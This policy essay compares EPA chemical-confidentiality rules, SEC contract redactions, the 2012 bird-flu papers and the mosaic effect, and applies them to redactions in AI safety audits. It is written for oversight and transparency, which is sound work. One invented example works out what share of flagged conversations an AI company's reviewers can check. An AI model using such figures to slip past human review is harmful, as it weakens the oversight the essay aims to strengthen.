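A regulator that samples from all secrecy claims, not only the contested ones, can estimate how often companies claim too much. Since 2016, Congress has required the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to do something close to this for claims about industrial chemicals, and has required companies to give evidence for most of those claims. In 2019, by contrast, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, stopped requiring companies to get approval before redacting their contracts. It now checks some of the redactions afterwards.

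### Chemical companies before 2016

Congress passed the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) in 1976 so that the EPA could learn about chemicals in commercial use and control the dangerous ones. Before a company makes a new chemical, it must notify the EPA and describe, among other things, the chemical's structure and planned uses. The act forbids the EPA from disclosing confidential business information (CBI). For the act's first 40 years, a company could usually get this protection just by marking text as confidential.

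In June 2005 GAO reported that about 95% of companies' notices to the EPA on new chemicals contained some information claimed as confidential, and it gave Congress the same figure in 2009. This is limited evidence of overclaiming, because a notice counts towards the 95% even if the company withheld only a sales forecast.

The EPA told GAO that it lacked the resources to challenge large numbers of confidentiality claims. It challenged about 14 a year, and companies withdrew nearly all of those claims. The EPA chose claims that looked doubtful, so the rest may have been better justified. Still, companies that withdrew a claim as soon as it was questioned probably had little need for the secrecy.

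The EPA had known about the problem for a long time. *Decades of Out-of-Control CBI* (Denison, 2010) describes a report that the agency commissioned from Hampshire Research Associates in 1992. By Denison's account, the report documented a steep rise in illegitimate claims during the act's first decade and how little the EPA could do about them. Denison worked for the Environmental Defense Fund (EDF), a campaign group that wanted stricter rules, but the EPA had paid for the research.

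Excessive secrecy hampered emergency planning. State agencies wanted the data so that they could warn rescue crews about highly toxic substances at a factory, but the act did not let the EPA share it with them. GAO's 2005 report recommended that the EPA make companies reassert their confidentiality claims after a certain period, and Congress adopted a version of that idea in 2016.

### Substantiation at filing

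The Lautenberg Act of June 2016 rewrote TSCA's confidentiality rules. A company that claims confidentiality must now state that it has taken reasonable measures to protect the information and that no other federal law requires disclosure. It must also have a reasonable basis for believing that disclosure would probably cause substantial competitive harm and, the MGKF Litigation Blog notes, that nobody could readily discover the information through reverse engineering.

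For most claims, the company must also submit supporting evidence, called substantiation, when it files. The EPA asks what harm disclosure would cause and how. It also asks who outside the company has seen the information, what precautions the company took, and whether the information appears in patents, safety data sheets or other public documents. A company official certifies the answers. A company can often answer the question about harm with general language about competition, but the EPA can check the answer about public documents.

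Companies cannot use these claims to hide health and safety studies. When a company keeps a chemical's identity secret, it must supply a generic name that describes part of the structure. If the EPA approves the claim, it gives the chemical a unique identifier, which lets readers find other documents about the same chemical without learning exactly what it is.

The law is much looser elsewhere. EPA's *CBI Claim Expiration* lists seven categories of information that companies can keep confidential without substantiation, including manufacturing processes, sales information, the names of suppliers and customers, and production volumes. The EPA does not routinely review these claims, and they do not expire. A company can have bad reasons for hiding information such as a production volume, though Congress may have thought these categories so obviously sensitive that requiring proof would waste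 time.

The EPA must decide whether to accept a confidentiality claim about the identity of a chemical already on the market within 90 days of receiving the claim. For other claims that need substantiation, the agency has to review only a representative subset of at least 25%.

### Approvals and denials

At first the new rules made little visible difference. Twenty months after the reform, EDF requested the public files on about 70 new chemicals. Schwarz and Denison (2018) reported from these files that the EPA had pervasively failed to make companies substantiate their claims adequately and had apparently failed to review the claims itself. EDF's *EPA still has a very long way to go on transparency* (2020) examined a list of 667 decisions that the agency released in December 2019. The EPA had approved 97.8% of the claims in whole or in part, and EDF called its explanations "exceedingly vague".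 EDF also found that the agency had let companies hide the names of chemicals in reports of substantial risks, which EDF considered illegal.

The figures then changed abruptly. The table omits cases in which the EPA approved some claims and denied others. The first row comes from Bergeson and Hutton's *EPA Publishes TSCA CBI Review Statistics* (2019), and the others from successive versions of the EPA's *Statistics for the TSCA CBI Review Program*.

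| Cases received up to | Approved in full | Denied in full | Denials as a share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2019 | 523 | 5 | 1% |
| June 2020 | 882 | 602 | 41% |
| October 2024 | 6,333 | 2,846 | 31% |
| April 2025 | 6,483 | 3,042 | 32% |

Between the first two rows, the EPA approved another 359 claims and denied another 597. It may have begun to apply a stricter standard or reached a large batch of unsubstantiated claims, but the totals do not show which. Companies are less likely to have suddenly become more secretive, so the earlier approval rate of 99% probably reflected lenient review more than careful claims.

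The most recent row covers 10,693 final decisions, including split cases, and the EPA rejected at least some of the claims in 39% of them. That is a high rate for companies that knew they had to give reasons. The 39% does not measure how much confidential chemical information should be public, because the EPA counts cases, which can each contain several claims, and combines chemical identities, which it must always review, with other information that it only samples. The figures also exclude the exempt categories. A denial does not prove bad faith, since a company can lose because it left a question blank or forgot about an old patent.

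The agency has also fallen behind on its reviews. From October 2024 to April 2025, its count of cases subject to review rose by 1,948. The backlog grew because the agency made only 464 final decisions in that time and closed another 973 cases that didn't need one. Its April table lists 17,364 cases under review, which is probably an error, because the other totals leave 7,520. The EPA also extended the deadline for a separate review of chemicals on its inventory from February 2024 to February 2026. It blamed some of the delay in 2024 on computer problems.

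The text stays confidential until the EPA rules on the claim. The EPA is supposed to do so within 90 days, but when it is late, even a company with a weak claim can keep the text secret for months or years.

### The reverse-engineering question

In 2017 the EPA issued a rule for updating its inventory of chemicals that companies make or process in the United States. The rule dropped questions that would have required companies to show that others could not readily discover a chemical's identity through reverse engineering. EDF sued, and the D.C. Circuit (2019) agreed that the EPA had been wrong to drop the questions. The court sent that part of the rule back to the agency, which added questions about reverse engineering in 2020. The court rejected EDF's four other challenges to the rule, according to TSCAblog's *D.C. Circuit Partially Denies Petition for Review of TSCA Inventory Rule*.

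The omission mattered because a company can sincerely believe a fact is a trade secret when its rivals already know it. If a manufacturer keeps the main ingredient of a floor sealant confidential, a competitor can buy a tin and have a laboratory identify the ingredient in a week. After that, the secrecy only keeps the ingredient from people who can't have it tested, such as the workers who apply the sealant.

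AI developers could face the same question. A competitor with access to a released model can measure how often it refuses harmful requests, how it scores on a public test and how much a given task costs. Redacting such results as trade secrets would mostly keep them from readers who cannot afford to repeat the tests. The question would not help with training methods or unreleased models, because outsiders cannot examine them this way. Some of METR's redacted evidence about Anthropic is of that kind.

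### The first claims expire

Most claims under the 2016 law last ten years, and the first began to expire on June 22, 2026. The EPA must give 60 days' notice, which it does by posting lists online and trying to message each company. A company that wants to keep its information confidential must request an extension at least 30 days before the claim expires. If it doesn't, the EPA can publish the information without further warning.

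For chemical identities, the ten years run from the first approved claim that any company made after the reform. A company that filed later may get less than ten years, as Mondaq's *The Chemical Compound Q2 2026* (2026) points out. The shared start date stops companies from keeping an identity secret indefinitely by filing in turn.

The first list covered the period to the end of July and contained 294 claims, according to *EPA Releases First List of CBI Claims Scheduled to Expire* (2026). Steptoe's *EPA Prepares for TSCA CBI Sunset Amid Industry Concerns and Litigation* (2026) says the EPA expected the process to affect several thousand submissions by the end of 2027. In the same article, Boucher discusses the chemical manufacturer Arkema's lawsuit to stop the EPA from releasing information.

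When a confidentiality claim is due to expire, someone at the company has to decide whether the secret still matters. By then, the product may have been discontinued or a patent may have revealed the formula. The EPA must also review every extension request, whereas it can skip reviewing up to three-quarters of ordinary claims when companies first make them.

The slides for EPA's *TSCA CBI Claim Expiration and Extension Requests* (2026) show two weaknesses in the procedure. First, a company can rely on the reasons it gave in an earlier filing. The EPA advises companies that write new answers to consider why they need another ten years, but an answer from 2016 can hardly address that. Second, if the EPA is late in giving notice or reviewing a request, it will not release the information until it has caught up. This is fair to the company, which did not cause the delay, but given the agency's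 backlog, some claims could last long past their expiry dates.

The EPA's lists show which claims were due to expire, but not how many companies let them lapse. A high lapse rate would suggest that much of the information no longer needed to be secret. If nearly every company renewed with its old answers and the EPA approved them all, the expiry rule would do little to make information public.

### How the SEC gave up advance approval

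Companies listed on American stock exchanges must file copies of their material contracts, which can contain prices, quantities and technical specifications that competitors would like to see. Until 2019, a company that wanted to redact part of a contract had to send the SEC a confidential treatment request with the full text and an argument for the redaction. According to *Redacting Proprietary Information and IPOs* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance), a successful request protected the redacted details for the length of the agreement and exempted them from freedom-of-information requests.

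The company had to show that disclosure would cause competitive harm and that the information was not material to investors. Thompson, Urcan and Yoon (2022), in *Do Companies Redact Material Information From Confidential SEC Filings?*, call these conditions "inherently contradictory", since investors would usually want to know a fact that could damage the company. The criticism is fair for prices and sales volumes, but a chemical recipe could be valuable to a rival without mattering to most shareholders.

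Since April 2019, companies have been able to redact contracts without first applying to the SEC. Thompson Coburn's *SEC adopts new procedure for confidential treatment requests and extensions* explains that the two conditions for redaction initially stayed the same. The SEC later replaced the competitive harm condition with a looser one, which only requires the information to be of a type that the company treats as private or confidential. This condition resembles the definition of confidential information that ended EPIC's challenge to the redactions in Facebook's privacy assessments.

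A company must still mark the contract as redacted in its list of exhibits, say so on the first page and put brackets where text is missing. SEC staff can ask for the full text and the company's reasons, and can tell the company to restore text if the reasons are inadequate. Investors can therefore see where text was removed, but nobody outside the companies that signed the contract has to read the redacted text before publication.

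### What redacted contracts show about motive

Economists have studied these contracts for two decades, partly because of a theory that companies would seldom gain by hiding bad news, since investors assume the worst when a company is silent. Researchers generally cannot read the missing text, so they study how investors and company insiders behave.

Verrecchia and Weber (2006), in *Redacted Disclosure*, found that when companies redacted contracts, the adverse selection part of the bid-ask spread rose. The spread is the gap between the prices at which dealers buy and sell a share, and the adverse selection part is what dealers add when they fear trading with someone better informed. Fewer shares were also on offer near the current price, and shares changed hands less often. Investors seemed to believe that others had information they lacked.

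Verrecchia and Weber also found that companies redacted more if they were in competitive industries or losing money, and less if they were issuing long-term debt. The result for competitive industries is evidence that companies redact to protect trade secrets. The result for losses is ambiguous, because a struggling company may want to hide how badly it is doing, but it may also be less able to survive if a rival copies its product.

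Companies going public have a particular reason to be open, because investors know little about them. Yet *Redacting proprietary information at the initial public offering* (Boone, Floros and Johnson, 2016) found that nearly 40% of a sample of 2,199 companies that went public between 1996 and 2011 redacted information from their registration filings. Those that redacted had more "underpricing", meaning that their shares sold for less relative to what the market then paid, so they in effect gave up money to keep the information secret.

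The existing owners of these companies behaved as if the secrets were valuable. They sold a smaller share of the company at the offering and were slower to sell their own holdings afterwards, and the companies raised more money from later share sales. Owners hiding bad news would have wanted to sell before it came out. This is good evidence that most of these redactions protected valuable information, but the findings are averages across hundreds of companies, and a minority could easily have had worse motives.

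Bao, Kim and Su (2022), in *Do Firms Redact Information from Material Contracts to Conceal Bad News?*, looked for that minority. To estimate when managers privately knew bad news, they used data on short sellers, who borrow shares and sell them in the hope of buying them back for less. Earlier research had found that short sellers and managers know many of the same things. Bao and colleagues measured short selling in each company's shares and removed the part that other factors could explain. The remainder predicted falling share prices and was higher at companies that later had to correct overstated accounts, so it was a plausible sign of hidden bad news.

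Companies with more of this unexplained short selling made more confidential treatment requests in the following quarter, even after Bao and colleagues controlled for competition. The link was stronger where more of the chief executive's pay depended on the share price, and where shareholders were less likely to sue or were watching less closely. Redactions were followed by worse profits and share returns when this short selling was high, and by better ones when it was low.

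This is the best evidence that some companies redact to hide bad news and that others do it for the permitted reason, but it does not show what any particular redaction covers. The three professors mention on the CLS Blue Sky Blog that Tesla made almost 3,000 redactions around two quarters of 2017 in which it lost $955 million. Those redactions look suspicious, but the bad news may also have been a real commercial secret. A company in trouble may have signed supply contracts on poor terms, and its other suppliers would demand the same terms if they found out.

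Managers may also be hiding information from people other than competitors and investors. In *Takeover Threats and Mandatory Disclosure Avoidance*, Bao, Su and colleagues found that managers facing takeover threats were more likely to redact. In *Tax-Related Disclosure Costs*, Su found the same of companies under closer scrutiny from the tax authorities, particularly those with foreign subsidiaries or uncertain tax positions. Neither is a valid reason for redaction under the SEC's rules. An AI company could likewise say it is redacting information to keep it from rivals when it actually wants to keep it from a regulator.

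Redactions can also mislead people who never see the contract. Saavedra (2023), in *Do firms follow the SEC's confidential treatment protocols?*, found that a widely used loan database rarely includes fees that borrowers had redacted. Someone who uses the database to calculate the cost of borrowing may get the wrong answer without seeing any redactions.

### After the 2019 change

Thompson and colleagues tested whether redacted text was as unimportant to investors as the rules require. According to SMU Cox's *Redacted* (2023), they measured how quickly share prices absorbed new information over the 253 trading days after a company filed a contract, using filings from January 2007 to April 2019. Prices adjusted more slowly when the contract was redacted. Company insiders also traded more just after filing redacted contracts, which suggests the missing text was worth knowing.

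After the SEC stopped requiring approval for redactions, they became 23% more frequent, and insider trading rose more after redacted filings than it had before the change. The speed at which prices adjusted did not change significantly. If the extra redactions had hidden a great deal from investors, prices might have adjusted even more slowly.

The 23% is the closest thing to a measure of how much redaction advance approval had prevented, but it combines two kinds. Some companies presumably redacted text that the SEC would have refused to protect. Others had legitimate secrets that they hadn't thought worth a lawyer's time to defend. Profitable companies with high research spending were among the most likely to start redacting, which fits the second explanation at least as well as the first. The rule changed for companies generally at the same time, and the pandemic followed within a year,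 so it is hard to be sure how much of the increase the rule caused.

Bao, Gong and Su later separated insiders' purchases from their sales. Insiders who bought shares after a redacted filing seemed to be signalling confidence in the company, whereas those who sold made higher profits over the next six months. These profits were especially large when the company had private bad news or trade secrets, or when the contract concerned research or licensing. Purchases and sales taken together are therefore a poor guide to motive, and the sales are more troubling.

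### Why companies make weak claims

Neither agency normally fines a company for a confidentiality claim that is merely weak. The company only has to disclose what it should have disclosed originally. A simple calculation with invented figures shows how this affects the company's incentives.

Let *B* be the benefit of hiding a passage, *q* the chance that a reviewer reads the claim and rejects it, *C* the cost of writing the substantiation and *P* the penalty for a rejected claim. The company expects to gain

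(1 − *q*)*B* − *qP* − *C*

and will make the claim if this is above zero. Suppose a reviewer checks a quarter of all claims and always spots a bad one, so *q* is 0.25. Substantiation costs $5,000 and there is no penalty. A passage that the company would hide out of habit, at a benefit of $4,000, is not worth claiming, because the expected gain is $3,000 − $5,000. But hiding an embarrassing failure might be worth $100,000, and then the company expects to come out $70,000 ahead. The penalty would have to exceed $280,000 to put it off.

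If the company doesn't have to substantiate its confidentiality claims and the reviewer checks only one redaction in twenty, the company can expect to gain by hiding both passages. Only a penalty of more than $1.9 million would deter it from hiding the failure.

Requiring substantiation therefore works mainly against careless claims. It does little to stop deliberate concealment, because a company with a lot to gain will pay someone to write a convincing justification. Deterring such a company takes a high chance of rejection or a real penalty. The model leaves out reputation, which could serve as a penalty if the agency named companies whose claims it had rejected. It also assumes that the reviewer can recognise a bad claim, which the EPA's early record gives some reason to doubt.

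### What an AI audit rule could copy

The EPA's experience suggests that requiring companies to give reasons for confidentiality claims achieves little until someone starts rejecting bad reasons. Even then, the EPA's figures do not show that companies became more restrained. Between the October 2024 and April 2025 totals, the agency added 196 full denials and only 150 full approvals. Some of those claims may have been in the backlog for years, though, so companies may have made them before they could learn which claims fail. The SEC's experience suggests that requiring advance approval reduces redaction, including some legitimate redaction.

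California's SB 53 gives AI developers more freedom to redact than the SEC gives listed companies. Both let companies redact without prior approval, but only the SEC's rules explicitly allow staff to ask for the missing text. California requires developers to explain their redactions, which is more informative than the SEC's standard first-page notice, but nobody has to check the explanation.

An AI rule could easily borrow several parts of the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA). For each redaction, a developer could answer the EPA's questions about public documents, outside access and reverse engineering, and attach the answers to the redaction log it gives the reviewer. Legislators could also name information that trade secrecy can never cover, as TSCA does for health and safety studies. The results of dangerous-capability tests and the existence of serious safety incidents would be obvious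 candidates, with an exception for details that would help an attacker.

Unique identifiers would be useful too. Anthropic could have given one to the incident it redacted from its August 2026 risk report. Readers could then see whether the next report mentioned the same incident, or whether an outside reviewer had examined it, without learning what happened.

An AI regulator is less likely to face a backlog like the one at the EPA, which has had more than 25,000 cases since 2016. Only a few companies develop the most advanced models, and a risk report may contain only a handful of redactions, so the regulator could review all of them rather than a sample. Deciding whether a redaction is justified would be harder, though, because no patent register or laboratory test can settle whether a training statistic would help a competitor.

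Spot checks after publication are harder to transfer to AI audits. To the extent that they work for the SEC, they do so because shareholders can sue over misleading filings and because misconduct leaves traces in share prices and insiders' trades. Misconduct at an AI developer whose shares are not publicly traded leaves no such traces. Even a listed developer's share price mostly reflects expected profits, so investors might not be concerned about a hidden weakness that would harm other people, and the price would not reflect it.

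The EPA can also demand information from chemical companies and publish it over their objections, while METR can do neither. If an evaluator without those powers adopted the substantiation questions, a company with a poor answer could decline to change the redaction, and the evaluator could only report that it had asked.

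## Withholding dangerous details: the bird flu papers of 2012 and the mosaic effect

The EPA and the SEC mostly deal with secrets that are worth money to a competitor. Other information is dangerous in almost anyone's hands. In one well-documented attempt to redact such information, an American advisory board asked two journals in late 2011 to publish two papers on bird flu without their methods. The government backed the plan and the journals were willing to try it, but the board reversed its advice about four months later.

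### Two papers without their methods

H5N1 bird flu seldom infects people and does not spread easily between them, but it often kills those it infects. *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks* (Gottron and Shea, 2012), a briefing for the US Congress, reports 604 confirmed human cases and 357 deaths by May 2012. Two research groups funded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) found that modified forms of the virus could spread through the air between mammals. Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group in Wisconsin submitted its paper to *Nature*, and Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam submitted its own to *Science*. NIH realised that the results could be misused only after the groups had submitted them.

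The government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) to review both papers. Its members have security clearances, which most scientists lack. *One Study, Two Paths* (Holtcamp, 2012) reports that all 23 members voted for redaction. The journals would publish the general conclusions and leave out the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The authors would also add an explanation of the work's purpose and safety precautions.

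NIH (2011) described these recommendations as non-binding, and the board had no legal power over either journal. In 2005 the US health department had asked another journal to hold back a paper on how terrorists might poison the milk supply, but the journal published it. This time both journals agreed to cooperate, but *Science* first wanted a "written, transparent plan" for getting the missing text to scientists who needed it.

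### The search for vetted readers

The government promised a secure way to share the full text. It then had to decide which body would hold it, who would qualify to read it, how to punish a reader who passed it on, and how to send it abroad. Flu researchers and public health laboratories in many countries had a plausible reason to ask for it.

American policy made this harder. Since 1985 the government had treated basic research as either open or classified. *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation for Dual-Use and Gain-of-Function* notes that classifying the papers was impractical because the scientists had worked in unclassified laboratories. Research also loses its exemption from export controls if the government insists on reviewing it for security before publication, and a professor might then need a licence to discuss it with a foreign student.

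Other countries also had a stake because, under an international agreement, they share flu samples and receive some of the benefits of the research done with them. In February 2012, a WHO group of 22 scientists and health officials from 11 countries met and called for full publication. The group worried that countries might send fewer samples if they could not see the results.

When the board met again in March, it asked about progress on the secure mechanism. Officials replied that they had not yet identified one, according to NSABB's *Draft Report on HPAI H5N1 Research that May Warrant Alternative Communication* (2012), which also confirms that none existed in November.

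### The reversal

At the March meeting, the board voted unanimously to publish a revised version of Kawaoka's paper in full, and by 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's after further clarifications. Collins (2012) explained in *Statement by NIH Director Francis Collins, M.D., Ph.D. on the NSABB Review* that the revised papers would help health officials watch for dangerous strains and did not appear to enable direct misuse. The board had also seen unpublished data on the disease and heard a classified security briefing.

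Ken Berns, a member of the board, gave Holtcamp another reason, which Collins did not mention. Officials had found that they "couldn't make redaction work", because there was no good international channel for the details and no agency wanted to run one. The omission matters because the board had been wrong to recommend redaction if the details were harmless, but if nobody could deliver them safely to the right people, they might still have been dangerous and the board was choosing the lesser evil. Gottron and Shea found that the board never stated how much weight it gave to each factor.

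Michael Osterholm, one of the six dissenters, accused officials of choosing the agenda and speakers to produce the reversal. His letter became public only because someone leaked it. His most specific complaint, reported by CTV News, was that the board heard how useful the papers would be for monitoring the virus but was not briefed on whether existing monitoring could find a dangerous strain in time. NIH answered his charges in its own letter. According to CIDRAP's *NSABB wants clarifications in Fouchier's H5N1 manuscript*, even the majority asked that the paper exclude additional information that would enable a more dangerous virus.

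*Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May 2012 and *Science* published Fouchier's in June. *Nature*'s editors, who had commissioned their own risk assessment, said that in future they would not consider redacting key details or restricting them to selected readers.

### Who had the better argument

Supporters of redaction feared that publishing the methods would show an attacker how to make the virus, or encourage more laboratories to make viruses that might escape. A pandemic could do so much harm that even a small increase in its probability might outweigh the scientific benefit. Supporters of publication answered that an attacker would still need considerable skill, that the virus might evolve the same ability in nature, and that other scientists could not check or build on experiments they could not repeat.

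The argument about monitoring had weaknesses. Some experts thought existing monitoring was inadequate for the task, and Kawaoka himself wanted laboratories to look for dangerous traits instead of a fixed list of genetic changes, which reduces the need to give every laboratory the exact list. The case for redaction also had a weakness. Scientists discuss unfinished work at conferences and seminars long before they submit it, so by the time the board saw the papers, it was probably too late to control who knew what was in them.

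American policy has since concentrated on earlier stages of research. Epstein (2025), in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, traces a series of rules under which agencies review risky experiments before funding them. Reviewers who first see a finished paper tend to approve it. *Rapid Proliferation of Pandemic Research* lists several disputes over publication, including one over the reconstruction of the 1918 flu virus, and in each the reviewers ultimately favoured publication. *A national framework for managing dual-use research of concern* still recommends the middle option that the board lacked, which is to give genuine researchers tiered access and record who has read what.

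Dangerous details are easier to withhold from an AI audit than from the flu papers, because flu scientists needed the methods themselves, whereas most readers of an audit need only the result and some reason to trust it. A few people at a government institute could read the withheld details for everyone else. The auditor and the company should choose those people before testing begins, when nobody yet knows whether the result will be embarrassing.

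### The mosaic effect

The board was protecting details that were dangerous on their own, but agencies also withhold harmless details because an adversary could combine them with others. This is called the mosaic effect, and American courts have accepted it as a reason for secrecy for decades.

The leading case is *CIA v. Sims*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1985. The requesters wanted the names of the institutions and researchers who had worked on MKULTRA, a CIA programme of the 1950s and 1960s on controlling human behaviour. A 1947 law made the agency's director responsible for protecting intelligence sources. The court let him withhold the researchers' names, and also the institutions' names, because an observer who knew the institution might work out who the researcher was. It reasoned that foreign intelligence services are skilled at drawing conclusions from details that look trivial,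 and that judges are poorly placed to second-guess the director about which details matter.

In *The Mosaic Theory, National Security, and the Freedom of Information Act* (2005), David Pozen accepted that the theory is basically valid but argued that agencies were using it to make claims nobody could disprove, especially after the attacks of September 11, 2001. In 2003, for example, an appeals court let the government withhold the names of people it had detained after the attacks, partly because terrorists might use a full list to map the investigation. Pozen wanted courts to examine such claims more closely.

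An invented example shows why the theory is sometimes right. An AI company reports that its software flags 6,000 suspicious conversations a day. It mentions in a job advertisement that it has a team of 20 reviewers, and in a conference talk that the average review takes 12 minutes. Each reviewer can handle 40 conversations in an eight-hour day, so the team can handle 800, or about 13% of those flagged. The company never published that figure, and it would be useful to someone planning to misuse the model.

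A member of the public who had read that "trained staff review flagged conversations" would want it too. Careful readers combine scattered facts the same way adversaries do, so a company that withholds every useful fragment also keeps outsiders from discovering that its claims are exaggerated. The argument has no natural limit, because a reviewer can never show that a fragment is harmless. The missing piece that makes it dangerous might be anywhere. The British tribunal faced this difficulty with the welfare department's fraud assessments.

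Four tests would keep the argument within bounds.

- The company tells the reviewer, in confidence, which other pieces an adversary would use and where they are available. "Someone might combine this with something" does not count.
- It explains what the combination would reveal. If the adversary could reach the same conclusion without the disputed passage, redacting it achieves nothing.
- It withholds the piece that matters least to readers. In the example, it could remove the average review time and state that staff review a minority of flagged conversations.
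- Someone with no inside knowledge tries to work out the secret from public material, once with the passage and once without. A difference between the two attempts is evidence for the claim.

The last test can miss things, because a foreign intelligence service may succeed where a tester fails. The Supreme Court relied on this point in *Sims*. But a company that fears such an adversary can at least say so and describe what the adversary would gain. Without that explanation, the reviewer has no more to go on than the trial judge had in *Vaughn v. Rosen*.

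### What a gap tells an adversary

A redaction can itself be a piece of the mosaic. Suppose a report covers ten areas of biology. The auditor writes that the model gave no meaningful help in nine of them, and the finding for the tenth is blacked out. The position of the black bar shows readers which area to try. A bar just wide enough for two digits narrows down the number under it. Labels also reveal information, as when METR suggested that one of Anthropic's "public safety" redactions also concerned operational security.

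The existence of a finding is the hardest thing to hide. A person who knows that someone has found a weakness can search for it with more confidence and a larger budget. The flu board never proposed hiding that H5N1 could be made to spread between mammals, so an attacker could have learned even from the redacted papers that the attempt could succeed.

An auditor can reduce these signals by treating every case alike. In the example, the auditor could give one overall result for all ten areas and keep the breakdown for the regulator. Readers would then lose nine reassuring results along with the worrying one. Using redaction markers of a standard size withholds less from readers, and the log can give the length of each redaction in broad bands, such as "less than half a page".

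Some redactions fail more simply, because the text can still be recovered from the file. In January 2019, reporters could read the blacked-out passages in a court filing by lawyers for Paul Manafort, Donald Trump's former campaign chairman. Bland, Iyer and Levchenko examined 11 popular redaction tools in *Story Beyond the Eye* (2023) and found that files could leak information about words even after a tool had deleted them. The three recovered text from hundreds of real redactions in public documents.

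Language models could make redacted text easier to guess. In *Anonymity at Risk?* (2024), Nyffenegger, Stürmer and Niklaus asked models to identify people whose names had been removed from Swiss court rulings. The models mostly failed, but they often succeeded on Wikipedia articles with the names removed, probably because much more had been written about those people. The tested models are now several generations old, so their failure on the rulings is weak evidence that current models would fail too. Before publishing, an auditor should have someone outside the project try to recover the redacted text from the final file.

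### Biological and cyber results in AI reports

Developers and government testers usually report hazardous results as scores, comparisons or thresholds, and leave out the questions and answers. Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 describes a trial in which people planned how to acquire a biological weapon. Those who had the model scored about two and a half times as high as those who had only the internet. Readers learn how much the model helped without seeing the plans, but they have to trust the graders' judgement of what made a plan good.

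A year earlier, Britain's AI Safety Institute, as it was then called, reported that several models had performed about as well as people with PhD-level training on more than 600 chemistry and biology questions. It kept the questions secret and identified the five models only by colour. There is an obvious safety reason to keep the questions secret, but naming the models would not have helped anyone make a weapon. Without the names, readers could not connect the results to products they might use.

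The flu board's November 2012 report lists four attributes of research that may justify restricted communication: the possible harm is substantial, it could happen soon, countermeasures are missing or inadequate, and misuse would require little further information or skill. A model's correct answer about a difficult laboratory step could have all four, but an overall score cannot have the last, because a percentage doesn't show anyone how to make anything. The board added that one very serious risk might outweigh the rest, and that applying the list requires judgement.

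Readers can also consider whether a hidden result helps or hurts the company reporting it. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold and that only trusted testers would initially get its strongest cybersecurity abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). A company has less reason to invent a result that restricts its sales than one that permits them, and customers can see whether the restriction is real. The announcement could still benefit OpenAI, which was preparing to sell shares to the public, because investors may take "dangerous" to mean "powerful". Even so, a hidden test needs more outside support when it finds a model safe enough to release.

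### The cryptography findings of December 2026

In the most prominent recent case, even the subject of the finding is secret. On December 2, 2026, American agencies disclosed that AI companies had privately told them of discoveries affecting some of the cryptography now in use. Three days later, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI, which said that researchers at each company had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies had restricted access to the findings. They did not name the affected algorithms and would not publish their methods or exact discovery timelines. A rival who knew when the work began and ended could estimate how much effort it would take to repeat it.

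Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptographic library, had published a guess on the first day. The National Security Agency (NSA) had advised organisations to look for certain algorithms in their systems. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) compared that advice with the agency's list of approved algorithms and noticed that the advice singled out a popular family of elliptic curves, which protect many internet connections, but not RSA, an older alternative. He concluded that the curves were probably broken or much weaker than experts had believed. Neither the companies nor the government had confirmed this by December 7, and the chief executive of Cloudflare, an internet company that officials had briefed, told people to assume that RSA was affected too.

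Whether or not Valsorda was right, the NSA could hardly have avoided giving such clues. Defenders cannot replace weak algorithms unless somebody tells them which ones are weak, and attackers can read the same advice. The agency could have told everyone to replace everything, but that would have been slower and more expensive, and it would not have put the most exposed systems first.

The silence also did harm. In *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, Johnson (2026) describes speculation that banks and large parts of the internet were days or weeks from being vulnerable. In *The world is not ending*, Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) report that a week of conflicting warnings rattled markets. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) fears that frightened organisations will rush changes to their systems and take down important services.

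Outsiders can check far more when companies publish their findings. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) openly described attacks on two algorithms, neither of which affected systems in use. *Some notes about Anthropic’s new results* (2026) explains that anyone could check the stronger attack by running the code and seeing whether it recovered the keys. The other attack was a subtler speed-up, which was harder to check. Even a computer-checked proof helps only if an expert confirms that it proves the right statement. In November, Anthropic also published papers on the mathematics behind the newer "post-quantum" standards, and outside cryptographers judged within days that the results posed no threat to cryptography in use.

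The public has only indirect evidence for the secret findings. Two competitors report that they found weaknesses independently, although they coordinated their statement and consulted the government closely on what to disclose. British officials have also confirmed that an undisclosed discovery exists and poses "no immediate threat", according to a news report quoted in Tsai's *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (2026). Perhaps more informative is that the companies plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than previously planned. Outsiders can partly check their progress, because anyone who connects to a website can see which encryption it uses. In principle, a company could also prove that it has a working attack without revealing how the attack works.

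The case lacks an independent expert who has read the findings and is free to object. Soghoian understands that the people who know the details are sworn to secrecy and risk losing access if they speak. He also cites a Reuters report that the NSA has shut down the companies' AI cryptography research and proposed getting a "first look" at future findings. The agency protects American systems but also breaks into foreign ones, so it has a reason to keep some weaknesses secret for longer than defenders would like. Soghoian suggests briefing outside cryptographers and letting them talk, and having the civilian standards institute speak for the government. Someone would still have to decide what the cryptographers could say, but they could comment on severity without naming an algorithm.

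### Vague and precise labels

Much of the confusion in December concerned severity. On the same day, the NSA called the discoveries part of a "significant threat", while a joint statement by the NSA and two other government bodies said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Both can be true of a weakness that is hard to exploit now but will become easier, but readers had to work that out. In *Pointers to cryptographic analysis*, a security specialist's guide to the commentary, Shostack (2026) called the NSA guidelines "not very clear". Johnson notes that neither the companies nor the government explained whether the discovery weakened the affected standards or broke them completely.

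A label can be precise about a redaction's content or its consequences, and the two kinds of precision affect safety differently. The following labels are for an invented passage in an audit of a model's biological abilities.

| Label | What a reader learns | What an adversary learns |
|---|---|---|
| "Public safety" | There is something hazardous here | The same |
| "The model's answers on growing a named pathogen" | The subject, but not how serious the result is | Which subject to ask about |
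| "Test answers. The model beat most experts without its safeguards. The released version refused every question. A government tester has read the answers and agrees" | How serious the result is, what the company did about it and who checked | The model has the ability, but its safeguards held in this test |

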